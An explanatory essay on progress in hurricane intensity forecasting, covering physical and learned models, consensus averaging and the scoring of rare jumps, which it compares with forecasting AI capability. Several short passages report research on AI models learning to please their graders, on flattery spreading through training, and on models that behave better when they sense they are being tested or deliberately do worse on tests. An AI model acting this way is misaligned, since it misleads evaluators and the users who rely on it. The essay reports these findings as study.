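A weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and calculates one wind, temperature and humidity for each box. It can't represent anything much smaller than a few boxes across. A hurricane's strongest winds blow in a ring around the eye, and the ring may be only 10 or 20 kilometres wide, so a model with 27-kilometre boxes spreads these winds over too large an area and makes them too weak. Gall and colleagues estimate that a model needs boxes 15 to 20 kilometres wide to produce anything resembling a hurricane, and 1 to 5 kilometres wide to represent its core adequately.

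Such detail requires a lot of computation. Halving the spacing quadruples the number of boxes in each layer and requires time steps about half as long, so the amount of computation rises about eightfold. Modellers therefore use a fine grid only around the storm. In 2012, the project helped to add a third grid to the Hurricane Weather Research and Forecasting model (HWRF), the US weather service's main hurricane model at the time. The outer grid had a spacing of 27 kilometres, and two inner grids, with spacings of 9 and 3 kilometres, moved with the storm. The finest grid covered about 0.5% of the outer grid's area. The weather service reduced the finest spacing to 2 kilometres in 2015 and 1.5 kilometres in 2018.

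NOAA launched a successor, the Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System (HAFS), in 2023. Cangialosi and colleagues found that for Atlantic intensity forecasts from 2023 to 2025 as a whole, HWRF and another older model were the best individual models at most lead times. In 2025 alone, the two versions of HAFS generally beat both.

*The Performance of Operational Regional Dynamical Model Forecasts* (Moskaitis, Doyle and Stern, 2024) reports that models like these now predict rapid intensification about as often as it happens. They don't always predict it for the right storms, though. They were consistently accurate for Hurricane Idalia in 2023 but failed badly for Otis two months later.

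### What produced the gains

*Recent Progress in Tropical Cyclone Intensity Forecasting at the National Hurricane Center* (Cangialosi, Blake and colleagues, 2020) traces three decades of official Atlantic forecasts. The table gives the forecasts' mean intensity errors in knots.

| Lead time (hours) | 1990–99 | 2000–09 | 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| 48 | 15.3 | 14.7 | 12.0 |
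| 72 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 13.8 |
| 120 | – | 21.0 | 15.2 |

Skill, averaged over lead times, rose from 9.4% in the 1990s to 15.7% in the 2000s and 23.9% in the 2010s, with the larger gain coming between the 2000s and the 2010s.

The best models also changed from statistical to physical ones. From 1996 to 2006, the main physical model had a skill of −6.9%, worse than the simple baseline, while SHIPS, the statistical model described earlier, had a skill of 6.4%. From 2015 to 2019, the physical model HWRF reached 23.7% and SHIPS 18.5%. For at least a decade, simulating the storm gave worse forecasts than a regression on the conditions around it. Physical models overtook the regression only after their grids, starting data and physics had improved.

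Cangialosi and colleagues, who worked on the forecasts, credit the gains to better physical models, supported by the improvement project, and to averages of several models, probability forecasts of rapid intensification and forecasters' judgement. This is an informed opinion, but we can't tell from the record how much each contributed because several changed at once. For example, HWRF's grid, physics and data assimilation all improved over the same years.

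The paper cites one experiment that isolates a single cause. DeMaria reran LGEM, the model based on the growth equation, with each storm's actual track in place of the forecast track. The intensity errors fell by up to 30%, mostly at the longer lead times. Better track forecasts have therefore probably improved intensity forecasts too, even though the two kinds of error are only weakly correlated. The track can matter a great deal, because a storm typically loses about half its wind speed in its first 12 hours inland.

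Progress on rapid intensification came later. *Operational Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Rapid Intensification at the National Hurricane Center* (DeMaria et al., 2021) calls a model useful if it catches at least some cases and is right at least half the time it predicts one. No model that forecast a single wind speed met this standard from 1991 until about 2015. In the early 1990s, the first physical model caught about 20% of Atlantic cases, but about 90% of its predictions of rapid intensification were wrong.

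Poor models may even have made forecasters more reluctant to predict rapid intensification. From 1986 to 1990, before these models existed, official Atlantic forecasts predicted it about 20% as often as it happened. After the models arrived, the figure fell below 10% and stayed there until 2000. It returned to about 20% once forecasters had the rapid intensification index. DeMaria and colleagues note that other changes may have contributed to the fall, including an earlier deadline for issuing forecasts.

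The improvement project measured recent progress using all the cases in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific combined in which rapid intensification either happened or was predicted by one of its main models. Between 2015–17 and 2018–20, the average error of a combined model forecast in these cases fell from 26.1 to 19.1 knots one day ahead and from 31.4 to 25.5 knots two days ahead. These are large gains, but each period covers only three seasons, and the errors vary a lot from year to year.

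The project still missed its original targets by a wide margin. The official two-day forecast error averaged 12.0 knots in the 2010s, compared with the project's target of 7 knots for its models. For predicting rapid intensification a day ahead, the best Atlantic model from 2016 to 2020 had a hit rate of 21% and a false alarm ratio of 50%, compared with targets of 90% and 10%. The official forecasts had a hit rate of about 14% in the Atlantic and 35% in the eastern Pacific.

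### Do extra observations explain better forecasts near the US?

From 2021 to 2025, the National Hurricane Center's forecasts were more accurate when US coasts were under a watch or warning. Track errors were lower at every lead time, and intensity errors were lower at three to five days ahead. In their review of the 2025 season, Cangialosi and colleagues write that the likely reason is the additional data available for these storms, especially from aircraft.

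This is plausible, but nobody tested it by comparing similar storms with and without the extra data. Storms that threaten the US differ from those far out at sea in many other ways. For instance, many storms that threaten the US will have crossed land and weakened three to five days after a warning, which may make their winds easier to predict.

The lead times at which forecasts improved also fit the explanation poorly. Errors in a storm's starting intensity matter most in the first few days, so if better measurements of the core were the main cause, intensity forecasts should have improved most at short lead times. The review reports no improvement at those lead times. The extra data may have helped mainly by improving forecasts of the track and the surrounding winds. Researchers could test this by running the same model on the same storms with and without the aircraft data.

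### What researchers can measure while an AI model trains

AI developers can observe their systems far more completely than meteorologists can observe a storm. They can read every number inside a model at any moment and save as many checkpoints as they can store. But they often don't know which of those numbers matter.

The simplest approach is to test each checkpoint with a score that registers small improvements, such as the probability of the right answer or the success rate over many attempts. The number of attempts limits what such a test can detect. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts has only about a 10% chance of seeing a success, and would need about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95%. An ability can therefore grow a lot before an ordinary test detects it.

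Researchers can also look for changes inside the model that come before changes in its scores. Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. It soon memorized its training examples but kept failing on new ones. Much later in training, it fairly suddenly began to get the new ones right, a pattern called grokking.

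Nanda and colleagues examined the finished network and found that it treated numbers as rotations around a circle and added the angles, using only a few frequencies. They then went back through the checkpoints and measured how well the network did with only those frequencies and how much worse it did without them. Both measures changed gradually, well before the score on new examples rose, so the network had been building the general method for a long time while still relying on memorized answers.

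This is good evidence that a sudden change in a test score can hide gradual change inside a model. But the researchers knew which frequencies to look for only because they had studied the finished network. Someone watching the first training run would have had the same numbers but could not have known which ones mattered. The task was also tiny and had an exact mathematical solution, which most of a language model's abilities lack.

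More recent work has tracked models' tendencies through training, as well as their abilities. In July 2026, the AI safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI published a test of whether reinforcement learning teaches models to please whatever grades them. They took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later checkpoints more often did what the grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This course project used a different model, so it doesn't refute the original result, but a pattern found in one company's training run may not hold in another's.

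No developer appears to have published a case in which an internal signal predicted a jump in a frontier model before it happened. The closest success is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming ability, but that forecast used the test scores of smaller models and predicted steady improvement. Companies may have better signals that they keep private.

### Towards equations for training

Meteorologists have equations for how air moves, heats up and exchanges moisture, so they can calculate a storm's next state from its present one. Some AI researchers are looking for equations that describe how a model's behaviour changes during reinforcement learning.

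*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. Here the population is the set of answers a model might give, and a trait is any feature of an answer, such as flattery. If training multiplies the probability of each answer by some growth factor, and each answer's trait stays fixed, then:

change in average trait = covariance of growth factor and trait / average growth factor

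Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering, and a training step multiplies their probability by 1.1 relative to the others. The covariance between flattery and the growth factor is 0.016, and the average growth factor is 1.02. Dividing the first by the second shows that the share of flattering answers rises by about 1.6 percentage points, to 21.6%. Flattery can spread even if it doesn't earn the reward itself, because flattering answers may happen to be better in some other way, much as a neutral gene can spread by sitting next to a useful one.

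The researchers first tried this on a simple model that chose from a short list of actions. They gave the actions a trait correlated with quality, and as expected, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. They also applied the method to small language models, where they had to estimate the equation's terms from samples.

By the same arithmetic, steady training could produce an apparent jump. Suppose a model uses a successful strategy in 1% of its attempts, and each training step gives that strategy the same 10% advantage. The strategy's share reaches about 9% after 24 steps, 50% after 48 and 91% after 72. This is the S-shaped growth of Verhulst's equation. Small errors in the inputs again cause errors in the predicted timing. If the advantage were 8% instead of 10%, the strategy would take about 60 steps to reach 50%. If it started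 at 0.1% instead of 1%, it would take about 72.

Starting conditions can also determine which strategy a model learns. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the strategies a model happens to try early can determine what it finally learns. Two models that score equally well before reinforcement learning could therefore end up behaving differently, just as two storms with the same wind speed can develop differently if their cores differ.

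*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 3 December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. One prediction is that, for a given amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader will reward.

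*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before the reasoning takes over. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the required variety by about the same factor. This relationship is precise enough to test, but it comes from a toy model.

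These theories are still much less useful for forecasting than a weather model's equations. A weather model calculates the whole state of the atmosphere a few seconds ahead, then starts the next step from the result. The Price equation gives only the next change in one average. To calculate the change after that, a forecaster needs the new covariance, which the equation doesn't supply. My flattery-style calculations run for 72 steps only because I assume that the advantage never changes.

 

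Developers wrote the rule that updates a model after each training step, and a computer follows it exactly. Even so, the only exact way to calculate the result of a training run is to carry it out, whereas a weather model can calculate tomorrow's weather before tomorrow comes. Researchers therefore need an approximation that takes much less computation than the run itself. Small training runs serve this purpose for loss, but they may be too small to show some abilities, just as a weather model's grid can be too coarse to show parts of a storm.

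### Who gets to look

Aircraft measurements of hurricanes become public almost as soon as the crew makes them, so forecasters, university researchers and private companies can all work from the same data. The companies that build the strongest AI models keep most measurements of them private. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than the ones they have released.

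Outsiders can see a sudden jump in capability on the day a model is released, even if the developer's staff saw its checkpoints improve gradually. Forecasters had a similar problem with Hurricane Otis, because they had no direct measurements of its wind before the first flight into the storm. With AI, the developer often has the earlier measurements that outsiders lack.

Outside evaluators get varying levels of access before a release. METR ran its own tests on Mythos 5 but relied mainly on Anthropic's material for Mythos 5.1, and some testers of Mythos Preview had only an early, weaker version. An evaluator who sees only one version near the end of development can judge how capable it is, but can't tell whether its abilities arrived gradually.

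Access doesn't help much if the tests are too easy or if models behave differently during them. METR's time-horizon tasks have become too easy for the strongest models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also warns that models can often tell when someone is testing them and behave better as a result, and that capable models might deliberately do worse on some tests. Hurricane forecasters have never had this second problem, because a storm doesn't change its winds when an aircraft measures them.

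Outsiders could learn more from a regular series of checkpoints, each tested with the same tasks and the same number of attempts. Olmo 3's developers already publish checkpoints, which let an independent researcher repeat the Apollo Research and OpenAI experiment on that model. A company could give evaluators the dated scores for a frontier model without giving them the model. If the evaluators could verify the scores, they could tell whether an ability had risen gradually before release.

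## Learned weather models, combined forecasts and events without precedent

Aircraft measurements and finer grids improve hurricane forecasts slowly and at great expense. Averaging the forecasts of several models costs almost nothing, and the National Hurricane Center has relied on such averages for years. Since 2025 its forecasters have also used models that learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. The best of these has quickly changed track forecasting but has been less of a breakthrough for rapid intensification.

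### Why averaging works

Suppose a storm's wind will be 100 knots tomorrow, and two models forecast 90 and 115. Their errors are 10 and 15 knots, but the average of the two forecasts is 102.5, an error of 2.5 knots. If the models had forecast 80 and 90, the average would have been off by 15 knots, the same as the mean of their two errors. The error of the average is never larger than the models' mean error, and it is smaller whenever some forecasts are too high and others too low.

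How much it helps depends on the correlation between the models' errors. Suppose there are *N* models, each with a typical error of *σ* and no general tendency to forecast too high or too low. If the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, then:

typical error of the average = *σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*)

With a typical error of 10 knots for each model, the average has these errors:

| Correlation between errors | 2 models | 5 models | 20 models |
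|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| 0.9 | 9.7 | 9.6 | 9.5 |

Twenty models that make nearly the same mistakes are worth little more than one.

The simplest consensus gives every model the same weight, which can be less accurate than using the best model alone when that model is much better than the others. If two models have typical errors of 10 and 14 knots, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their plain average has a typical error of 10.4 knots. Giving the better model 81% of the weight reduces the error to 9.7 knots.

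A corrected consensus uses each model's past performance to set its weight, and also removes its habitual bias. In simplified form:

consensus = *w*₁ × (forecast₁ − bias₁) + *w*₂ × (forecast₂ − bias₂) + …

If a model has usually been 6 knots too low, the calculation adds 6 knots to its forecast. The National Hurricane Center's main version is HCCA, which came out of the improvement project described earlier.

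The correction doesn't always improve the forecast, because forecasters have to estimate the weights and biases from a limited number of storms. Cangialosi and colleagues found that in 2025 HCCA was the best consensus for Atlantic tracks at every lead time. For intensity, it was no better than the plain average in the Atlantic and only slightly better in the eastern Pacific. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate weight to each member of the agency's plain averages and got very similar results to equal weights. Kaplan and colleagues found much the same with the weights in their rapid intensification index.

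### How DeepMind's model learns

Alet and colleagues describe WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that Google DeepMind developed with help from the National Hurricane Center. The researchers trained it on about 20 terabytes of global weather data going back to 1979 and a table of about 10 megabytes that lists the positions, winds and sizes of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones. To keep the much larger weather dataset from dominating training, they gave extra weight to errors in a storm's position, wind and pressure.

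A forecast starts from the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, on a grid with points about 28 kilometres apart. The model predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, along with how likely a storm's centre is to be at each point on the map and how strong and large a storm there would be. It then forecasts the next six hours from the predicted atmosphere, and repeats this until it reaches 15 days. A separate program joins the predicted centres into tracks.

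The model's inputs don't include the storm's measured wind, so it estimates the wind from the surrounding atmosphere. For real forecasts, the researchers shift the model's output to match the storm's latest observed wind and phase out this adjustment over 48 hours.

WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts intensity well on a much coarser grid than physical hurricane models need, because it learns which winds have usually accompanied similar surroundings instead of simulating the storm's core. Alet and colleagues conclude that coarse weather data contain more information about intensity than researchers had recognized. Small differences in the core can still determine whether a storm intensifies, so a model that greatly improves the average forecast may be unable to predict which of two similar storms will intensify.

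The model deals with that uncertainty by producing an ensemble, usually of 50 forecasts. The forecasts differ partly because they come from four networks trained from different random starting values, and partly because the researchers feed a short list of random numbers into the network at every step. The same numbers affect the whole globe, which helps keep each forecast physically coherent.

The training score matters too. If researchers train a model to minimize its squared error, it learns to predict the average outcome. WeatherNext Cyclones instead uses the continuous ranked probability score, which judges a whole ensemble:

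score = average distance from members to the outcome − ½ × average distance between members

Lower scores are better. In the earlier example, a quarter of storms gain 40 knots and the rest gain 4. A model that always predicts the average gain of 13 knots has a mean score of 13.5, while one that always predicts 4 knots scores 9. An ensemble with a quarter of its members at 40 knots and the rest at 4 scores 6.75, the best possible. This kind of training therefore rewards a model for keeping the dangerous minority of cases in its forecast.

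Large ensembles also make rare outcomes easier to see. An outcome with a 1% chance will be absent from a 50-member ensemble about 60% of the time, but it should appear in around ten members of a 1,000-member ensemble. An ensemble of that size is practical because a 15-day forecast takes just under a minute on one specialized chip, and all the members can run at once.

### The record so far

On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's average track error five days ahead was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' ensemble, the leading physical one. Its intensity error three days ahead was 3.75 knots smaller than that of a version of HAFS, the US hurricane model. Alet and colleagues equate that improvement with about ten years of progress in physical models.

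The National Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's model experimentally in 2025. The center's official forecasts are a harder test for the model than any single physical model, because human forecasters can consult everything available, including DeepMind's model. WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports 2026 results up to 6 September.

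| Season | Track, compared with the official forecast | Intensity, compared with the official forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2025 | Slightly better from 12 to 72 hours | Worse at 12 and 96 hours, comparable at other lead times |
| Eastern Pacific, 2025 | Better from 48 to 120 hours | Best single model up to 48 hours, then behind the regional hurricane models; official forecast among the best throughout |
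| Atlantic and Pacific, 2026 to 6 September | Better, by up to 30% at five days | About equal |

The 2025 comparisons leave out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, which came before the model was available. The 2026 figures are preliminary and come from James Franklin, a former head of the agency's hurricane forecasters. He and several of the agency's staff are co-authors of DeepMind's paper. The forecasts are public, so outsiders can check the results. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced in August that the company was also making the model open source.

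HCCA was the most accurate intensity forecast in the 2026 figures, ahead of both DeepMind's model and the human forecasters. Alet and colleagues had already found that the model was most useful for intensity in combination with others. They mixed it with the agency's plain averages, using weights fitted to 2022 storms:

| | Weight on DeepMind's model | Average reduction in the consensus's error |
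|---|---|---|
| Track | 75% for latitude, 89% for longitude | 28% |
| Intensity | 42% | 6% |

So physical models still contribute a lot to intensity forecasts. Combining them with the learned model works because its errors are often less correlated with those of physical models than physical models' errors are with each other. Wallace Hogsett, then the National Hurricane Center's science officer, called the two kinds of model highly complementary in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026).

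Learned and conventional models differed widely on Hurricane Isaias, which struck Destin, Florida, as a category 2 storm in October 2026. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first sent the storm towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model pointed to the Florida Panhandle from the start. Three days ahead, it predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the main physical ensembles had the storm arriving at least a day late, according to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026).

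Human forecasters were still more consistent. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its early forecasts jumped around while the official forecast moved steadily east. WPLG Local 10 explains that the National Hurricane Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to avoid such swings, because people use each forecast to make costly decisions, such as whether to evacuate.

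### Rapid intensification and the trouble with averages

Two evaluations of DeepMind's model on rapid intensification reached different results. Alet and colleagues report that it scored 0.5 on the critical success index (hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms), compared with just under 0.3 for leading physical models. But Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin found in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* that the official forecast had a higher hit rate and a higher critical success index than every model the forecasters consulted in the Atlantic in 2025. DeepMind's model did about as well as HWRF, the older physical hurricane model.

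Much of the difference probably comes from how each group used the ensemble. Alet and colleagues counted the share of members that predicted rapid intensification and issued a "yes" when it passed a threshold, which they could set to whatever worked best. The National Hurricane Center scored the ensemble's average wind. If 40% of members gain 40 knots and the rest gain 10, the ensemble gives a 40% chance of rapid intensification, but its average gain is only 22 knots, which counts as a forecast that it won't happen. Averaging reduces the typical error partly by smoothing away extremes, so it is a poor way to forecast a jump. The two studies also covered different sets of storms, so the threshold may not account for the whole gap.

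An independent test from October 2026 also found different results for location and strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three learned ensembles with the European physical one on 178 storms that reached hurricane strength. One of the three was FGN, a global DeepMind model that generates its ensemble the same way as WeatherNext Cyclones. Of the 53 storms from 2025, 41 had enough usable forecasts to score for location, and FGN beat the physical ensemble on about 90% of those 41.

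However, FGN's peak winds were too weak, and the physical ensemble's were more accurate. WeatherNext Cyclones may not share this weakness, because it has separate outputs trained on storm records, whereas Chalumeau and colleagues took FGN's winds from its coarse atmospheric grid. FGN did reproduce the way wind rises as central pressure falls, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between the two, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. A model can therefore capture the relationship between two features of a storm and still make the whole storm too weak.

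### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025 as a category 5 storm. The National Hurricane Center had forecast a category 5 landfall almost three days earlier, when Melissa was only category 1. According to Cangialosi and colleagues, the center had never before predicted category 5 for a storm that weak. Two years earlier, the intensity forecast for Hurricane Otis was still too low nine hours before landfall.

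The track forecast was also very good. Four days before landfall, the official forecast put the storm over western Jamaica, with an error of about 11 nautical miles. DeepMind's model was the best individual model for Melissa's track, and slides from NOAA rate it as comparable to or slightly better than the official forecast. For intensity, the official forecast beat every model at nearly every lead time.

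DeepMind's model seems to have helped mainly by making forecasters more willing to predict an extreme outcome. WPLG Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that it made them more confident in issuing unusually aggressive forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues credit both learned ensembles and recent improvements in the physical hurricane models. Hogsett told the National Weather Service that the learned models had converged very early on the likely track and intensity. But he warned against judging them by one storm and noted that physical models had done better on others.

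Nobody can say what the forecasters would have predicted without the model. But agreement between two kinds of model that usually make different mistakes is stronger evidence than agreement between two similar ones, and the forecasters could reasonably have treated it that way. Melissa's peak strength was still hard to predict, and every system underestimated it in one forecast examined in *AIFS-TC*.

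### An intensity system built in a few hours

DeepMind's model took a large specialist team to build. In August 2026, researchers at the University of Cambridge and the European Centre published AIFS-TC, which is about as accurate for intensity. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 built AIFS-TC in a few hours. One scientist described the goal, the permitted data and the scoring method in ordinary language. Claude downloaded the storm records, designed 112 input features, wrote and trained the models, and ran the evaluation. Its first solution was too complicated, so the scientist told it to simplify, which didn't make the results worse. The researchers then checked its work.

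AIFS-TC corrects the European Centre's own learned weather model, AIFS, which forecasts tracks well but makes storms far too weak. The correction is itself a small consensus. It averages five sets of decision trees and five neural networks, each trained with a different fifth of the storms left out, and gives the trees 60% of the weight. Cases of rapid intensification counted double in training. The system learned from storms between 2016 and 2024, and the researchers tested it on 2025. These are the average intensity errors for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, in knots:

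| Forecast | All cases | Rapid intensification |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS, uncorrected | 35.3 | 71.1 |
| AIFS-TC | 11.0 | 20.9 |
| DeepMind's model | 10.7 | 23.8 |
| Official forecast | 10.7 | 20.1 |

The differences among the last three rows are not statistically significant. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the official forecast, because forecasters had to issue it before the data behind the other two was available.

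Claude started with a good open weather model and a well-kept public record of storms, so its achievement was to combine them quickly and well. The result means that new hurricane models may soon be easy to make. Adding them to a consensus forecast improves it only if their errors differ from those of the existing models, and models trained on the same few thousand storms could easily make the same mistakes.

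### Storms stronger than any in the training data

All these models learned from records that include very strong storms. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed such storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an older learned model, to see what happens without them. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

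The researchers measured strength by central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. They made several versions of a weather record covering 1979 to 2015:

- the full record
- a record without any moment when pressure in the tropics fell below 988 millibars, which removed roughly all storms of category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data
- a control, with a quarter of the data removed at random but all the strong storms kept
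- two records without strong storms in just one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic

They trained five networks on each record and tested them on 20 category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting points per storm. (The categories are approximate, because the weather record makes storms look weaker than they were.)

Networks trained on either the full record or the control set forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. Networks trained without any strong storms failed. When a forecast began a day before the storm crossed 988 millibars, the predicted strengthening slowed sharply near that pressure, and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980. When it began a day after the crossing, with the storm already stronger than any in the training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. The control rules out the smaller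 amount of training data as the cause.

Ordinary tests wouldn't have revealed the problem. The networks that failed were as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker storms and even the tracks of the category 5 storms.

Networks whose training data lacked strong storms from only one basin did much better on storms there. They predicted strengthening for every storm tested, and category 5 pressures for many. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the network trained without strong storms from that basin did about as well as one trained on all the data. It could apply what it had learned from strong storms in other oceans.

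The record without strong tropical storms still contained many mid-latitude storms with equally low pressure, but that similarity wasn't enough for them to help. Mid-latitude storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air rather than from a warm sea, so their winds and pressures are related differently. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* applies the idea of learning from other regions to Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024.

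The experiment used one model, which was trained to produce single forecasts rather than an ensemble. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same weakness because they learn in broadly the same way, but they didn't test any. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026) gives similar evidence for other kinds of weather.

DeepMind's results don't show whether its model can forecast storms of unprecedented strength. Alet and colleagues say the results challenge the view that machine learning handles extremes poorly, and cite Hurricane Milton, which struck Florida in October 2024. Days before landfall, the model's ensemble forecasts clustered tightly around the correct location. Milton wasn't in the training data, but other category 5 storms were. The cited success was also in forecasting the track, which Sun and colleagues' networks could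 do without having trained on any strong storms. To test whether DeepMind's model can predict unprecedented strength, researchers would have to retrain it without the strongest storms.

Building physics into learned models may make them more reliable in new conditions. *FAST-ML* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps a version of Emanuel and Zhang's pair of equations for wind and core moisture, and uses a neural network only to estimate how strongly shear and dry air weaken the storm. This nearly halved the false alarm ratio for rapid intensification without missing more cases. The model also did well on selected eastern Pacific storms after training on Atlantic ones. Like Sun and colleagues' basin test, this shows that learning can carry over between oceans, but not that it carries over to storms stronger than any on record.

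### Combining forecasts of AI progress

A trend line for AI capability has a somewhat different limitation from FourCastNet's. Extending a rising line predicts scores higher than any in the data, and those predictions are often right, but the line can't predict a change in its own slope or a sudden step. A line fitted to two years of steady progress will forecast more steady progress. Its stated uncertainty will probably be too small, because it reflects only the scatter of those two years.

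Adding more trend lines does little to fix this, because they all use the same past scores. If a new training method lifts the next model 8 points above all eight of Epoch AI's curves, their average will be at least 8 points too low. This is the case in the averaging formula where the correlation is close to 1.

Forecasts based on different evidence are more likely to have different errors. A forecaster could combine a trend line with a prediction from planned training compute, the results of fine-tuning smaller models, and the judgement of people who know what developers are training on. These could still fail together, for example if a new method made all the past data misleading. Nobody has a long record of such forecasts for the same models, so forecasters can't reliably estimate their correlations or give them precise weights. A plain average is safer for now.

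Forecasters also need to combine probabilities, not just central estimates. Suppose the trend implies a gain of 7 points on the capabilities index over six months, with a typical error of 2 points. A gain of 13 or more would then have a chance of about 0.1%. If there is also a 10% chance of a jump that adds 6 points, the expected gain rises only from 7 to 7.6 points, but the chance of gaining at least 13 rises to about 5%. Publishing only the expected gain would hide nearly all of that difference, just as the average wind in DeepMind's forecast can hide the ensemble members that intensify rapidly. Forecasters can't estimate the 10% from a trend without jumps, so they have to use past jumps or the conditions that may precede them.

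Past jumps in other fields could supply some of that evidence if their causes are similar enough. AI Impacts' collection of jumps includes ships and superconductors, which may resemble AI progress only as much as mid-latitude storms resemble hurricanes. A jump in one AI ability seems a closer match for a jump in another. For example, if reinforcement learning sped up progress in mathematics and programming, it might do the same in another field once developers can check answers there automatically.

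Researchers could test this idea by copying Sun and colleagues' design. They would collect histories of many AI abilities, use all but one to build a method for predicting jumps, and check whether it gives higher probabilities before jumps in the ability they left out. With so few clear jumps, the first results would be very uncertain, but they would indicate which abilities are similar enough to learn from.

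## Scoring forecasts of rare jumps and deciding when to act

We can't tell from a single new model whether a forecast that gave a jump a 10% chance was right. To judge such forecasts, we need to score many of them together. Average error, the usual score for hurricane forecasts, is unsuitable because it favours people who ignore the rare cases.

### Why average error rewards caution

In an earlier example, a quarter of storms gained 40 knots and the rest gained 4. If a forecaster has to give the same number for every storm, 4 has the smallest average error, although it misses all the dangerous storms. With only two possible outcomes, predicting the larger one reduces the expected error only if its chance is above 50%. The chance of rapid intensification is seldom that high, so a forecaster trying to minimize average error would hardly ever predict it. For three decades, official Atlantic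 forecasters rarely did, although they may have had other motives too.

The share of forecasts that were right doesn't show whether a forecaster can predict rare events. If an event happens in 10 of 100 cases, a forecaster who never predicts it is right 90% of the time. The table compares this forecaster with three others.

| Forecaster | Times predicted | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share right | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Critical success index |
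|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts it | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 0% | – | 0% |
| Cautious | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 92% | 40% | 33% | 33% |
| Bold | 20 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 86% | 80% | 60% | 36% |
| Always predicts it | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10% | 100% | 90% | 10% |

The cautious forecaster's hit rate is 4 out of 10, the false alarm ratio is 2 out of 6, and the critical success index is 4 out of 12 (4 hits, 6 misses and 2 false alarms). The index leaves out the 88 cases in which the forecaster correctly predicted no jump, so a forecaster can't get a good score just by being right about quiet cases.

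The bold forecaster is right less often than the one who never predicts the event, but has the highest critical success index. Predicting one more event tends to raise the index if the event's odds (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) are higher than the current index. If the index is one third, the event's probability must be above 25% (odds of 1:3). A forecaster scored on this index should therefore predict some events even when doing so raises the expected average error.

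As Cangialosi and colleagues explain, the index penalizes misses and false alarms equally, though a miss may do far more harm. The index also depends on how common the event is. A forecaster who always predicts the event scores 10% if it happens in 10% of cases and 30% if it happens in 30%, so scores are comparable only between forecasts of the same cases.

### Hurricane scores and official targets

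The National Hurricane Center uses the critical success index to score forecasts of rapid intensification. For storms from 2023 to 2025, the official forecast had a higher index and a higher hit rate than the models in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. These scores cover only storms that intensified rapidly, so they would leave out false alarms for storms that never did. In 2025, for example, Jerry did not strengthen as forecast. Leaving out such storms could favor forecasts that predict rapid intensification too readily.

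Another of the agency's comparisons avoids this problem by including every case in which rapid intensification happened or was forecast. In that comparison, official Atlantic forecasts had smaller errors than the models at nearly every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, official forecasts were among the best up to 36 hours ahead. Some models and consensus forecasts beat them at longer lead times, but there were few cases at that range.

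The official forecasts' tendency to underestimate storm intensity has been shrinking for at least a decade. In 2025, Atlantic forecasts had little bias up to three days ahead but were still clearly too low at four and five days.

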